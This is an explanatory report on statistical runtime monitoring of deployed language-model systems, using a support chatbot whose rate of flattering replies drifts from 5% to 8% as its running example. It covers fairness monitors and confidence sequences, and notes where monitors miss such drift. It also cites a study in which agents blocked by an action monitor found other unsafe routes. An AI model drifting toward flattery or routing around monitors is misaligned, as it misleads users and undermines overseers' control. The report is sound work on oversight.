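# Statistical monitoring of deployed AI systems: detecting behavioural drift before any output breaks a rule

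## Checking single outputs and watching many of them

Runtime verification means checking a program while it runs. A second, smaller program follows the first step by step and reports when a step breaks a rule written beforehand. Early work dealt with spacecraft software and Java code. Researchers now apply the technique to AI systems built on large language models, the models behind chatbots. Rules about single steps are poorly suited to detecting gradual changes in these systems. Over thousands of replies, a model can become more flattering or more evasive without ever sending a reply that anyone would forbid. Statisticians have methods for detecting that sort of change, and researchers in runtime verification have long proposed that their monitors should compute statistics as well as check rules. Statistical monitoring of deployed AI systems combines these statistical methods with runtime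 verification.

### A run, a rule and a verdict

Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. An *event* is any observation of the system that its designers choose to record, such as a function call or one reply from a chatbot. A *monitor* is the program that reads the events as they occur, and a *run*, usually called a *trace* in the literature, is the sequence of events it observes from one system. A *property* is a condition that a run either satisfies or violates, so Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, can treat it as the set of acceptable runs. For a traffic light, one property is that yellow never comes directly after red. The monitor's *verdict* is what it reports about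 the property.

The field's standard example is a rule about iterators in the Java programming language. An iterator is an object that returns the elements of a collection one at a time. According to the Java documentation page *Interface Iterator&lt;E&gt;*, hasNext returns true if any elements remain, and next returns the next element or throws an error if none remains. From this, researchers wrote a rule, or property, that a program must call hasNext and get true immediately before every call to next. The documentation does not require this, but it is a safe habit.

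A monitor for the rule needs to store only which of three states it is in. It starts in "unknown". When hasNext returns true, it moves to "more", where a call to next is safe and returns it to "unknown". When hasNext returns false, it moves to "none". A call to next from either "unknown" or "none" is a violation. Given the run hasNext (true), next, next, the monitor reports a violation at the third event, even if the collection held two elements and the program worked perfectly. A real program has many iterators, so the monitoring tool in effect keeps one copy of the monitor for each.

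If nothing has gone wrong after the first two events, the monitor still cannot report "true", because the next call might break the rule. Leucker and Schallhart therefore ask for at least three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. The monitor should report true or false only when every possible continuation of the run would lead to that verdict, and it should do so as soon as this is the case.

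Runtime verification takes its name from a workshop in Paris in July 2001, which Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roșu started after meeting at NASA's Ames Research Center. *An Overview of the Runtime Verification Tool Java PathExplorer* (Havelund and Roșu, 2002) describes their tool, which checked running Java programs against properties written in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". Many of the field's techniques came from model checking, an older method that needs a model of the system because it examines every run the system could produce, whereas a monitor examines only the run it observes. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes this as giving up completeness in order to be more widely applicable. That trade-off suits language models, because nobody can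 list every reply a model might give, but anyone with access to the logs can read the replies it gave.

Rules about the order of events carry over fairly directly to language models working as agents, which call other software to get things done. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) considers a rule, much like the one for iterators, that an irreversible action on any object requires a prior approval for that object. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system, Agent-C, that checks an action while the model is still generating it and, if the action would break a rule, backs up and samples another. Its test cases were retail customer service and airline ticket reservation. The evidence that order rules add much is limited, partly because of the benchmarks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports that the records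 in existing security benchmarks contain so few approvals and timestamps that the order rules reduce to a list of risky actions, and matching keywords would give the same verdicts.

### Ten thousand permissible replies

Suppose a company's support assistant sends 10,000 replies a day. Some flatter the customer a little ("what a sharp question") and some are plain, and the company permits both. A *judge*, which is a model that grades another model's replies, gives each reply a *behaviour score* of 1 if it flatters and 0 if it is plain. For months 5% of the replies, or 500 a day, score as flattering. Then the share rises to 8%, or 800 a day, and stays there. The figures are invented, but the problem is real. *Behavioural drift* is a shift in the mix of replies to comparable questions, and here it has happened without any single reply being at fault.

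A monitor that enforces the company's actual policy cannot detect a change in the rate of flattery. The policy permits flattering and plain replies in any order and proportion, so every possible run satisfies it. The monitor would report no violation whether 5%, 8% or 80% of a day's replies were flattering. By Leucker and Schallhart's requirement, the correct verdict is "true" before the assistant has sent its first message, and monitoring could stop at that point.

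A rule forbidding flattery would do little to help the company detect the change. At a rate of 5%, the first violation comes, on average, with the twentieth reply, about three minutes into the first day if the replies come evenly. Strictly speaking, the monitor's verdict is then "false" permanently. If the monitor instead restarts after each violation, the company receives about 500 reports a day before the change and about 800 a day afterwards, all of the same kind. Staff would have stopped reading them long before the change.

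The iterator rule had a similar problem. In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues monitored the tests of 200 open-source Java projects against 199 published rules, then inspected violations by hand. They call the iterator rule the field's "de facto pedagogical example", yet of the 154 violations of it that they could classify, 150 (97.4%) were harmless and 4 were bugs. Programmers had often made sure that an element remained by other means, such as checking that a list was not empty. In a second round on 18 larger projects, 183 of 196 violations were harmless. Legunsen and colleagues count each harmless violation as a false alarm, but from here on this report uses the term as statisticians do, for an alarm raised when the monitored quantity has not changed. Under either definition, the same problem applies to flattery, because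 if ordinary, acceptable behaviour constantly breaks a rule, violations of that rule don't show when the behaviour changes.

### From verdicts to numbers

Yet counting the useless reports is enough to find the answer, because their number rose from 500 a day to 800.

A monitor reads the values a system produces, so it can gather statistics during a run and use them to assess quantities such as how many, how often and how long on average. This requires a specification language that can express such quantities. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019) propose one in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, a report from a European research network. They point out that runtime verification borrowed its languages from static verification, the analysis of programs without running them. Those languages are deliberately limited in what they can express, so that an algorithm can always decide questions such as whether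 two specifications mean the same thing. Runtime verification needs only a procedure that turns a specification into a monitor and a way to evaluate the monitor on a run, so it can give up that guarantee and use much richer languages.

Ahrendt and colleagues suggest two directions, richer data going into the monitor and richer outcomes coming out. Their simplest example of the second is an algorithm that searches the past for a violation, which can count violations instead with little change. Similarly, a monitor that checks whether every request got an answer can report the longest or average response time. They consider stream runtime verification promising. In this approach, introduced with the tool Lola, a monitor turns incoming streams of data into outgoing ones. By 2019 researchers had used such monitors on computer networks and unmanned aircraft. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*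 (2021) later formalized richer outcomes as quantitative properties, which assign a run a value where an ordinary property gives only yes or no.

"No more than 600 flattering replies in a calendar day" is still a yes-or-no property. A simple machine that resets at midnight can check it with 602 states, one for each count from 0 to 600 and one for the violation. A limit on the last 10,000 replies needs many more states, because the machine must also record which replies were flattering so that it can adjust the count as old ones drop out of the window. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking and information integrity, notes that ordinary temporal logic about the past can state "a drift alarm fires within k steps" but not a bounded rate of false positives over a rolling window. The logic has no arithmetic over many events, so the second property needs a special encoding or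 a richer language.

A monitor's numbers vary partly by chance. Suppose the company pays for each score and so has the judge score only 200 replies a day, picked at random. Those 200 replies are a *sample*. The *distribution* of the scores is the list of possible scores with the probability of each. Since there are only two possible scores here, one number is enough to describe the distribution. That number is the *rate*, the probability that a reply is flattering. The company can't observe the rate directly. It sees only the share of flattering replies in the sample, which varies from day to day even when the rate is constant. At a steady 5%, the sample contains 10 flattering replies on average, and the count falls between 4 and 16 on about 97 days in 100. At 8%, the average is 16. A day with 14 flattering replies could easily occur at either rate.

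A *hypothesis test* is a fixed procedure for such cases. It starts from the hypothesis that nothing has changed, works out how often chance alone would produce a count at least as high as the one observed, and rejects the hypothesis if the answer is "very rarely". The company has to choose what counts as very rarely, and the choice costs something either way:

| Alarm if the daily sample of 200 contains | Chance of a false alarm on a day at 5% | Chance of an alarm on a day at 8% |
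|---|---|---|
| 16 or more flattering replies | 4.4%, about 16 a year | 54% |
| 20 or more flattering replies | 0.27%, about 1 a year | 18% |

With the stricter threshold, the company gets one false alarm a year and takes between five and six days, on average, to detect the real change. The looser threshold shortens that delay to about two days but produces a false alarm about every three weeks.

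More data eases the dilemma. If the judge scores all 10,000 replies, the daily count at a 5% rate stays between roughly 457 and 543 on 95 days in 100, and a count near 800 is practically impossible without a change. Even then, concluding that the assistant now *tends* to flatter more is an inference from the replies counted to the system that produced them and the replies it will send tomorrow. The arithmetic above is also based on the assumptions that the replies are independent of one another, that customers' questions are comparable from day to day, that the company knows the old rate to be exactly 5%, and that the judge's standards never change. Real deployments can violate all of these assumptions.

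How useful the proposal of Ahrendt and colleagues can be for deployed language models therefore depends on two questions. The first is which quantities the extension lets a monitor define and compute from a stream of replies, and which facts about a system cannot be determined from any single run. The second is what a monitor can guarantee about how rarely it raises false alarms and how soon it raises true ones when it tests the same assistant every day for as long as the assistant is in service.

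## What a runtime monitor can compute from one run

### Queries that return numbers

Work on the first question began with network protocols. *Collecting Statistics over Runtime Executions* (Finkbeiner, Sankaranarayanan and Sipma, 2005) extended temporal logic with queries such as "what is the average number of packet retransmissions", so that an operator could find out that a network was resending more and more packets before anything failed outright. The corresponding yes-or-no property, that no packet needs infinitely many transmissions, can't give this warning because it holds for every finite run.

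The queries combine experiments and aggregate statistics. An *experiment* either returns a value at one position in the run or fails there. An *aggregate statistic* combines the values from many positions into a minimum, maximum, sum or count, and an average is a sum divided by a count. For the support assistant, "this reply is flattering" is an experiment that succeeds on flattering replies and fails on the rest. Dividing the number of successes by the number of replies gives the share of flattering replies. Finkbeiner and colleagues require that a monitor can update each aggregate from its previous value and one new event, so the monitor needs to store only a few numbers however long the run gets.

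Queries can also be nested. One of the original examples counts how often one process enters a shared section of code while another is waiting, then takes the largest count over all the waiting periods. A company could use the same construction to find the largest number of flattering replies in any one conversation. Ordinary temporal formulas can still be used, as experiments whose only value is "true". *Statistics and runtime verification* describes LarvaStat, a tool that added statistics to an existing monitor in a similar way. Its intended uses included intrusion detection and user modelling.

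So runtime verification has been able to compute the share of flattering replies for two decades. But these queries return a value for a finite recording, and a deployed assistant keeps replying with no planned end, so the share may change from one day to the next.

### Maxima, averages and final verdicts

In *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, Henzinger and Saraç define what it means for a monitor to track a number during a run that never ends. A quantitative property *p* assigns a value *p(f)* to each infinite run *f*. A *verdict function* *v* assigns a value to each finite beginning of a run, and this value is the monitor's output at that point. The outputs can only approach *p(f)*, so the definitions concern where they end up:

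- *v* approximates *p* from below on *f* if lim sup *v(f)* ≤ *p(f)*. The limit superior is, roughly, the highest level to which the outputs keep returning.
- *v* approximates *p* from above on *f* if *p(f)* ≤ lim inf *v(f)*, where the limit inferior is the lowest such level.

If the two sides are equal, *v* monitors *p* on that run. Approximation alone is a very weak requirement, because a program that outputs 0 forever approximates every response time from below. Henzinger and Saraç therefore compare monitors by how closely they approximate *p* and how much memory they need to do so.

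The main example is a server that receives requests and acknowledges them one at a time. The response time is the number of events between a request and its acknowledgement. The monitor can set a counter to 0, add 1 to it and compare two counters, but it cannot copy one counter into another. Two counters are still enough to track the longest response time. Counter *y* holds the longest wait so far, and *x* counts the current wait while it is shorter than *y*. When *x* reaches *y*, the monitor resets *x* and continues the count in *y*. The monitor always outputs *y*.

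Suppose four requests wait 3, 2, 5 and 2 events. Both counters start at 0, so the machine counts the first wait directly in *y*, which reaches 3. During the second wait, *x* reaches 2 and *y* stays at 3. During the third, *x* reaches 3, and the machine then continues the count in *y*, which reaches 5.

Henzinger and Saraç compute the average response time with three counters and a machine that can divide. The counters could hold the number of answered requests, the total time those requests waited, and the time the current request has waited.

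| Request | Wait | Longest wait so far | Average wait so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.00 |

How the values in the last two columns change matters more than the extra counter. The longest wait never goes down, so if the operator has promised that no request will wait more than 4 events, the third request breaks the promise and no later event can undo that. This promise is a *safety property*, meaning that every violation shows after finitely many events. The iterator rule is one too. The average can go up or down, and Henzinger and Saraç point out that no monitor whose output moves in only one direction can track it on every run.

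A monitor also cannot determine from a finite run whether the long-run share of flattering replies will be below 7%, because later replies can always change the share. Suppose 8,000 of an assistant's first 100,000 replies were flattering, a share of 8%. If the next 60,000 are all plain, the share falls to 5%, and with enough further plain replies it approaches 0. In the classical definition, a property is *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would permanently settle whether it holds. This property is not monitorable, because no continuation of any finite run would settle it. A monitor that can issue only final verdicts would report "inconclusive" for as long as the assistant is in service.

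One option is to let the monitor revise its verdicts later. Henzinger and Saraç discuss a four-verdict scheme in which "currently true" and "currently false" replace "inconclusive". An estimated rate is likewise provisional, as is any alarm based on it.

Much of their mathematics concerns memory. For a server with two kinds of request that can overlap, a monitor needs four counters to track both maxima exactly. With three, it can track one exactly and underestimate the other. They prove that for some properties every additional counter improves the approximation. Saving a few counters could matter in a small embedded device but matters little for a chatbot, where a counter takes a few bytes and every behaviour score requires a call to a second model.

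### Frequencies in the long run

Ferrère, Henzinger and Kragl (2019) studied properties that depend on how often events occur, such as which event is the most common. They proved that a monitor needs roughly one counter for each kind of event if it must have the exact answer after every event. A monitor that tracks a web server's requests by address could therefore need over four billion counters for version 4 of the internet protocol alone. If the monitor only has to settle on the right answer eventually, four counters are enough.

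The method finds the most common event by comparing two candidates at a time. The monitor counts how often a favourite and a challenger occur over a round of, say, ten events. The more frequent one becomes the favourite, the monitor picks a new challenger from the stream, and the next round lasts eleven events. Two counters track the candidates, and the other two track the length of the round and the position in it. Short rounds often select the wrong candidate. As the rounds get longer, chance decides fewer of them, until the most common event becomes the favourite and remains so.

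Four counters are also enough to check linear inequalities between frequencies, such as "flattering replies make up less than 7% of all replies", and any combination of them using "and", "or" and "not". A simple count works just as well when there are only two kinds of reply, so this method has an advantage only if the company sorts replies into thousands of kinds.

The proof assumes that the events come from a connected *Markov chain*. A Markov chain moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state, and it is connected if it can get from any state to any other. Under that assumption, the monitor converges to the right answer with probability 1. Ferrère and colleagues leave open how long this takes, except when events are independent and of only two kinds. In that case, if the more common kind has probability *p*, then after *n* events it has occurred more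 often than the other with probability at least 1 − (4*p*(1 − *p*))^⌊*n*/2⌋. For *p* = 0.55 and *n* = 1,000, this bound is 99.3%.

For detecting drift, the assumption of fixed probabilities is a bigger problem than the lack of a deadline. Ferrère and colleagues state that they take past behaviour to be representative of the future. An assistant whose rate of flattery moves permanently from 5% to 8% can't be a connected Markov chain, because it never returns to its old states. The theorem's guarantee that a monitor will eventually describe a system correctly applies only to systems that don't change.

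An average over a whole run responds slowly to change. Suppose the assistant has sent a million replies over 100 days, 5% of them flattering, and the rate then rises to 8%. At the same daily volume, the share over the whole run will take another 200 days to reach 7%. To detect the change sooner, a monitor has to give recent replies more weight, and the simplest way is to count only recent replies.

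### A window as a property

Drift monitoring over a recent window could be seen as the same old search for violations, only with a more complicated property, such as "the share of flattering replies in the last 10,000 is below 7%". This is a safety property because a run violates it at a definite reply, the one that brings the count in the window to 700, and no later reply can undo the violation.

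The objection is right about the form of the property, but how to write it down is less obvious, because ordinary temporal logic has no arithmetic and each of its formulas is only true or false at a given position. "At least two of the last three replies were flattering" can be written as a list of the three pairs of positions that would make it true. The same kind of list for 700 out of 10,000 would have more than 10^1,000 entries. Shorter encodings exist, but they all have to build a counter out of true-or-false parts. A state machine that stores the last 10,000 scores needs 2^10,000 states, although a computer can hold those scores in 1,250 bytes. No finite number of states is enough to compute the exact share over the entire run.

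Richer languages avoid the problem. Metric first-order temporal logic, which the monitor MonPoly uses, can refer to particular customers, payments and time limits. Versions with aggregation operators can also count, sum or average the matching events in a time window, separately for each customer. In a stream language, the window takes three lines:

- *flattering* is the behaviour score of the current reply.
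- *total* is the previous total, plus *flattering* now, minus *flattering* 10,000 replies ago.
- *alarm* is true when *total* is at least 700.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* rates two current stream monitors, RTLola and TeSSLa, as strong on this kind of numerical work and weaker at matching names or recipients across events, which MonPoly does well. A stream monitor is therefore the natural choice for a single behaviour score.

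A violation means the same thing in all of these languages. If the judge scored the replies correctly, an alarm means that at least 700 of the last 10,000 were flattering. It does not establish that the assistant's underlying flattery rate is now above 7%. If the replies are independent and the rate is steady at 6.8%, a given window of 10,000 violates the property about 22% of the time. At a steady 7.2%, a window satisfies it about 21% of the time. The monitor is correct about the window in both cases, but estimating the underlying rate requires further assumptions and a different kind of guarantee.

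The property also tests the rate of flattering replies, not whether that rate has changed. An assistant that has sent 7.5% flattering replies since its first day violates it without having drifted, but the alarm will hardly ever go off for one whose rate triples from 2% to 6%. A company could write a better property that compares the latest window with an earlier one, and a stream language can express that too. Every drift detector defines a property, which is the set of runs on which it raises no alarm. Drift monitoring can therefore always be described as detecting "property violation", but that description doesn't specify how often a run from an unchanged system would violate the property.

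Ferrère and colleagues note that runtime verification work on computing aggregates during a run very rarely assumes a probabilistic model. They cite one exception, RT-MaC, which Sammapun, Lee and Sokolsky presented in 2005. The monitor uses hypothesis testing to attach a confidence level to its verdict on a probabilistic property.

### Robustness, forecasts and statistics of the stream

Researchers have applied several quantitative monitors to AI systems, but most don't detect drift.

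Some monitors measure how far a single run or input is from failure. REDriver, a monitor for self-driving cars, calculates how close signals such as speed and distance are to breaking a traffic rule. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) adapts RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) to language models used as classifiers, for example to label a sentence as positive or negative. RoMA takes one sentence and produces up to 1,000 variants by swapping words for others with similar meanings. For each variant, it records the model's confidence in its second choice of label. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and estimates the probability that a random variant would keep the original label.

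Levy and colleagues checked RoMA's estimates against Exact Count, an algorithm that computes the probability exactly. The two differed by no more than 1%. On some networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, while RoMA took under 16 minutes. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification of AI systems for regulators, treats that comparison as confirmation that statistical methods are accurate enough for critical uses. This is generous, because Exact Count is practical only for very small networks, with around 300 neurons in the collision-avoidance case, so nobody can check RoMA's estimate for a large language model against an exact answer.

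Even a perfect RoMA estimate would describe only one sentence on one occasion, so it could not show drift by itself. A company could monitor drift in robustness by running RoMA on the same sentences every week and comparing the average scores.

Other monitors forecast whether the current run will go wrong. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. Before deployment, the ProbGuard system reduces recordings of the agent to a few abstract states, such as "stove on, agent in kitchen", and counts the moves between them to build a Markov chain. In the example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 moves from the starting state, which gives a probability of about 17%. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up its current state and calculates the probability that the agent will never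 reach an unsafe state. If that probability is below a threshold (0.86 against a threshold of 0.9, for example), ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt or, in a stricter mode, stops the agent.

In tests with a household agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the warnings cut the share of unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 14.1%, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe outcomes to 2.6% and completed tasks to 10.4%. On a driving simulator, a threshold of 0.3 flagged none of the safe drives and warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead. A threshold of 0.5 flagged 75% of the safe drives. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 recordings, fewer than their analysis requires for a formal guarantee, so these results show that the forecasts can be useful, but their accuracy remains uncertain.

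ProbGuard does not update the chain after deployment. If a new version of the underlying model turns the stove on twice as often, ProbGuard keeps using 17%, and its forecasts become wrong without warning. AgentGuard, another framework from 2025, keeps updating a similar probabilistic model from the agent's inputs and outputs while the agent runs. Its forecasts can follow a change in behaviour, but to report the change, a monitor would have to compare the new probabilities with the old ones and decide whether the difference is more than chance.

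In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, an overview of runtime verification and language models, Ferrando (2025) discusses RoMA and ProbGuard (then called Pro2Guard) together as two ways of supervising a model from the outside. Ferrando sorts the monitoring of language models into syntactic checks for forbidden text, semantic checks against rules, and prediction of problems. Ferrando places distribution shifts under prediction, as something a monitor might anticipate.

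Monitors that examine one run at a time are poorly suited to the support assistant's problem, which is that 8% of its replies are now flattering, up from 5%. RoMA could establish whether rewording a customer's question changes how a model classifies it, but not whether flattery has become more common. ProbGuard would need an unsafe state to steer away from, and there isn't one, because the company permits every reply. Detecting the drift requires computing a statistic across many replies and comparing it with its earlier value.

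### What monitors of language-model agents check

Most recent work on agents takes a different approach. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. It finds that runtime monitoring is the most mature form of enforcement, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. The review defines a safety property as a temporal formula about one plan, which is a finite sequence of actions. It excludes chatbots that do no planning, so a study of our support assistant would not have qualified.

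Checking actions one by one has limits even within a single task. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers want enforcement to cover whole plans. That would extend monitoring from one action to one task, but drift takes place over thousands of replies.

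*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* has five rules that are typical of what such monitors check. Each requires some form of approval before one kind of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or operating a device. The researchers checked recorded runs with MonPoly and their own reference monitor. At least one rule fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that face malicious instructions, and on 29.3% of the runs with no attack. In the banking tasks, at least one rule fired on 79.2% of the harmless runs, since ordinary banking involves many payments. Some further rules include time limits or small counts, such as three device operations in six hours. These rules come closest to statistics, but their limits are fixed in advance and their counts cover only a few actions.

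Each of these verdicts concerns one recorded run. Scoring each run 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't would give a usable stream of behaviour scores. In the study, the share of harmless runs on which a rule fired ranged from 16.7% to 34.8% across 22 models, so a company that replaced one model with another might see its rate double. Such a difference could also be due to chance. For example, GPT-4o's rate of 29.3% comes from 123 harmless runs and has a 95% interval of 22.0% to 37.8%.

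## From one run to the system behind it

GPT-4o's rate of 29.3% is exact for the 123 recorded runs, but the interval around it estimates the probability that a harmless run sets off a rule, which nobody observed. Most questions about deployed systems concern such probabilities, because a company cares more about the assistant than about the particular replies it has counted.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, separate the two with a sequence of coin tosses in which every toss may use a different coin. For the support assistant, each reply is a toss, heads means flattering, and a coin's bias is the probability that this particular reply would flatter. Three quantities then need separate names:

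- The *observed share* is the number of heads so far divided by the number of tosses.
- The *average rate* is the mean bias of the coins used so far.
- The *current rate* is the bias of the latest coin.

Suppose the assistant flatters at a rate of 5% for 100 days and at 8% for the next ten, with 10,000 replies a day. The average rate is 5.27%, the observed share is very close to that, and the current rate is 8%. A monitor can compute the observed share exactly, with one stored number and no assumptions, but it has to infer the average and current rates.

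Estimating the average rate so far takes only weak assumptions. The current rate is harder to estimate, because the monitor sees only one reply generated at that rate and has to assume something about how the rate relates to earlier ones. The long-run share also can't be estimated without such assumptions, because later replies can always change it. Cano and colleagues show that this holds even if the monitor only has to be right with high probability. However, some of the usual assumptions make drift impossible to detect.

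### Monitoring a bank's loans

The frequency monitors of Ferrère and colleagues eventually converge to the right answer, but with no general guarantee for a run of a given length. Work on fairness has supplied such guarantees. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, use a Markov chain to model a bank that receives loan applications from two groups, A and B. From a start state, the chain moves to a state for the next applicant's group, then to "granted" or "refused", and eventually back to the start. The monitor observes the states but not the probabilities of the moves between them.

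The specification is an arithmetic expression over those probabilities. One common choice is *demographic parity*, the probability that an applicant from A gets a loan minus the same probability for B. It is 0 if the bank grants loans to both groups equally often. The monitor estimates it in four steps:

1. Whenever the run reaches an applicant from group A, the monitor records 1 if the bank grants the loan and 0 if it refuses. It keeps a separate record for B.
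2. It pairs the first entry for A with the first for B, the second with the second, and so on, and subtracts. Each difference is −1, 0 or 1.
3. It averages the differences.
4. It adds and subtracts an error bound and outputs the resulting interval.

This works because the next move of a Markov chain depends only on its current state. The entries for A are therefore independent and share the same mean, and the expected value of each difference equals the demographic parity. If one group applies more often, the monitor holds that group's extra entries until it can pair them. Shuffling independent entries doesn't change their distribution, so the monitor stores only how many held entries there are of each kind, which takes little memory.

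The error bound comes from *Hoeffding's inequality*. If *n* independent values lie in a range of width *w*, their average is within *w*√(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of error the user accepts. In an invented example, 1,000 people from each group apply, and the bank grants 600 loans to A and 520 to B, a difference of 8 percentage points. With *w* = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 8.6 points, so the interval runs from −0.6 to 16.6 and the bank may be treating both groups alike. If the shares are the same after 2,000 applicants from each group, the interval is 1.9 to 14.1, which excludes equal treatment. In tests on a simulated bank, each update of the monitor took about 13 millionths of a second.

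A company could use the same construction to check whether its assistant flatters customers who complain more often than it flatters other customers. If the company measures only the flattery rate, the expression has a single term and *w* is 1.

### Right each time or right every time

Henzinger and colleagues define two guarantees. Let *φ* be the true value of the specification and *M*ₜ the interval the monitor outputs after *t* events.

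- A monitor is *pointwise sound* if, for every *t*, the probability that *M*ₜ contains *φ* is at least 1 − δ.
- It is *uniformly sound* if the probability that *M*ₜ contains *φ* for every *t* is at least 1 − δ.

The definitions differ only in whether "for every *t*" stands outside or inside the probability, but the difference matters greatly in practice. With a pointwise sound monitor, a company that decides in January to read the interval once, on 1 June, has at most a 5% chance of being misled. If staff look every morning and call a meeting the first time the interval excludes 5%, the chance that a wrong interval prompts a meeting can exceed 5%, because each look is another chance to see one.

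Over an infinite run, Hoeffding's pointwise interval is certain to be wrong at some time. The proof uses a fair coin and the law of the iterated logarithm, which says that the lead of heads over tails (or the reverse) keeps returning to about √(2*t* ln ln *t*). The 95% interval allows for a lead of only √(2*t* ln 40). The first expression exceeds the second only once *t* passes about 2 × 10^17, so the theorem alone is not a practical concern for someone running a chatbot. In practice the guarantee weakens far sooner, because every look at the data adds some chance of error.

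Statisticians already had a name for uniformly sound intervals, *confidence sequences*. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define a confidence sequence as a series of confidence intervals that are all valid simultaneously, however long the series runs. The uniformly sound fairness monitors use their mathematics. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that an analyst can keep recalculating such an interval and stop at a time that depends on the data without losing control of the error. Staff can therefore check the results every morning and use them to decide when to stop.

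A uniform interval is wider than a pointwise one. For 10,000 replies and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's pointwise interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. A crude way to make it uniform is to divide the permitted error of 0.05 among all replies, allowing 0.05/(*n*(*n* + 1)) at reply *n*. The allowances start at 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042, and over an unlimited number of replies they add up to 0.05. By reply 10,000 the allowance has fallen to 5 in ten billion, which widens the interval to plus or minus 3.3 points. An observed share of 5% would then be compatible with a true rate of 8%.

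Two improvements narrow the gap. The crude method treats reply 10,000 and reply 10,001 as separate chances of error, although the running average barely changes between them. *Stitching* groups replies into blocks, each several times longer than the last, and divides the permitted error among blocks instead of replies. Ten thousand replies fill only about ten blocks. The formula in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* gives an interval of plus or minus 3.0 points, a modest gain that grows as the run gets longer.

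The larger gain comes from the variance of the scores. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a rate of 50%, where scores vary most. At 5%, nearly all the scores are 0 and their average is much more stable. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, give a formula that measures the variance during the run. (The alignment in the title is between a mathematical model and the system it describes.) Applied to flattery scores, it gives these results:

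| Method, after 10,000 replies | Guarantee | Interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | pointwise | ± 1.4 |
| Hoeffding, error divided among all replies | uniform | ± 3.3 |
| Stitching | uniform | ± 3.0 |
| Stitching with measured variance, rate of 50% | uniform | ± 2.2 |
| Stitching with measured variance, rate of 5% | uniform | ± 1.0 |

The uniform interval in the last row is more than twice as wide as an ordinary pointwise interval that uses the variance, which would be about plus or minus 0.4 points at a 5% rate. It is still narrow enough for a company that wants to tell 5% from 8%. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) extends variance-based widths to many more kinds of estimate, but its guarantees are approximations that become accurate as the sample grows.

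### From a bank to a chatbot

All the fairness monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* assume a Markov chain with fixed probabilities, and the more accurate ones also have to observe its full state. A language model generating text formally fits this description if the text in its context window counts as the state, because the next token (a word fragment) depends only on that text. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes a model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a context window of at most *K* tokens. If both are 100,000, there are about 10^500,000 states. The bank monitor learns from repeated visits to the same state, but a chatbot will practically never return to the same long conversation.

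A company could use a few coarse states instead, such as "complaint" and "flattering reply", but these may not form a Markov chain. Whether the assistant flatters an annoyed customer may depend on what the customer wrote five messages ago, which the label "complaint" leaves out. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, address this problem for a bank whose monitor cannot see applicants' credit scores. Their solution requires that the hidden chain has no fixed cycle, starts in its long-run distribution, and has a known bound on its *mixing time*, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops affecting where the chain is likely to be.

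Cano and colleagues show why the bound is necessary. A system might toss one of two coins, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time, and very rarely switch between them. In the long run, half the tosses are heads. But if the system uses the first coin for 10,000 tosses, a monitor that assumes independent tosses will report about 90% heads with a narrow interval. Those tosses contain no evidence of the second coin, so only outside knowledge of how slowly the system switches can prevent the mistake.

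Even with that knowledge, the intervals can be too wide to use. For a single behaviour score, the pointwise bound for hidden states is Hoeffding's bound multiplied by 3√*τ*, where *τ* is the bound on the mixing time. If *τ* is 100 replies, 10,000 replies give an interval of plus or minus 41 points, and getting back to 1.4 points takes 9 million replies, or about two and a half years of the assistant's work. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, a simulated bank with 171 hidden states had a calculated mixing-time bound of about 170,590 steps. After about 700 million steps, the interval for the difference between the groups still ran from −1 to 1, which covers every possible value. The paper acknowledges that the mixing-time bound was very pessimistic, but the researchers could calculate one because they had built the bank. Nobody has a comparable model of a language model and its customers.

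Scoring only one reply per conversation would remove much of the dependence, since a new conversation usually starts with a fresh context. Some would remain, because a delivery failure can bring in hundreds of similar complaints on the same day, and support questions tend to follow a weekly pattern, a fixed cycle that the monitor's assumptions exclude.

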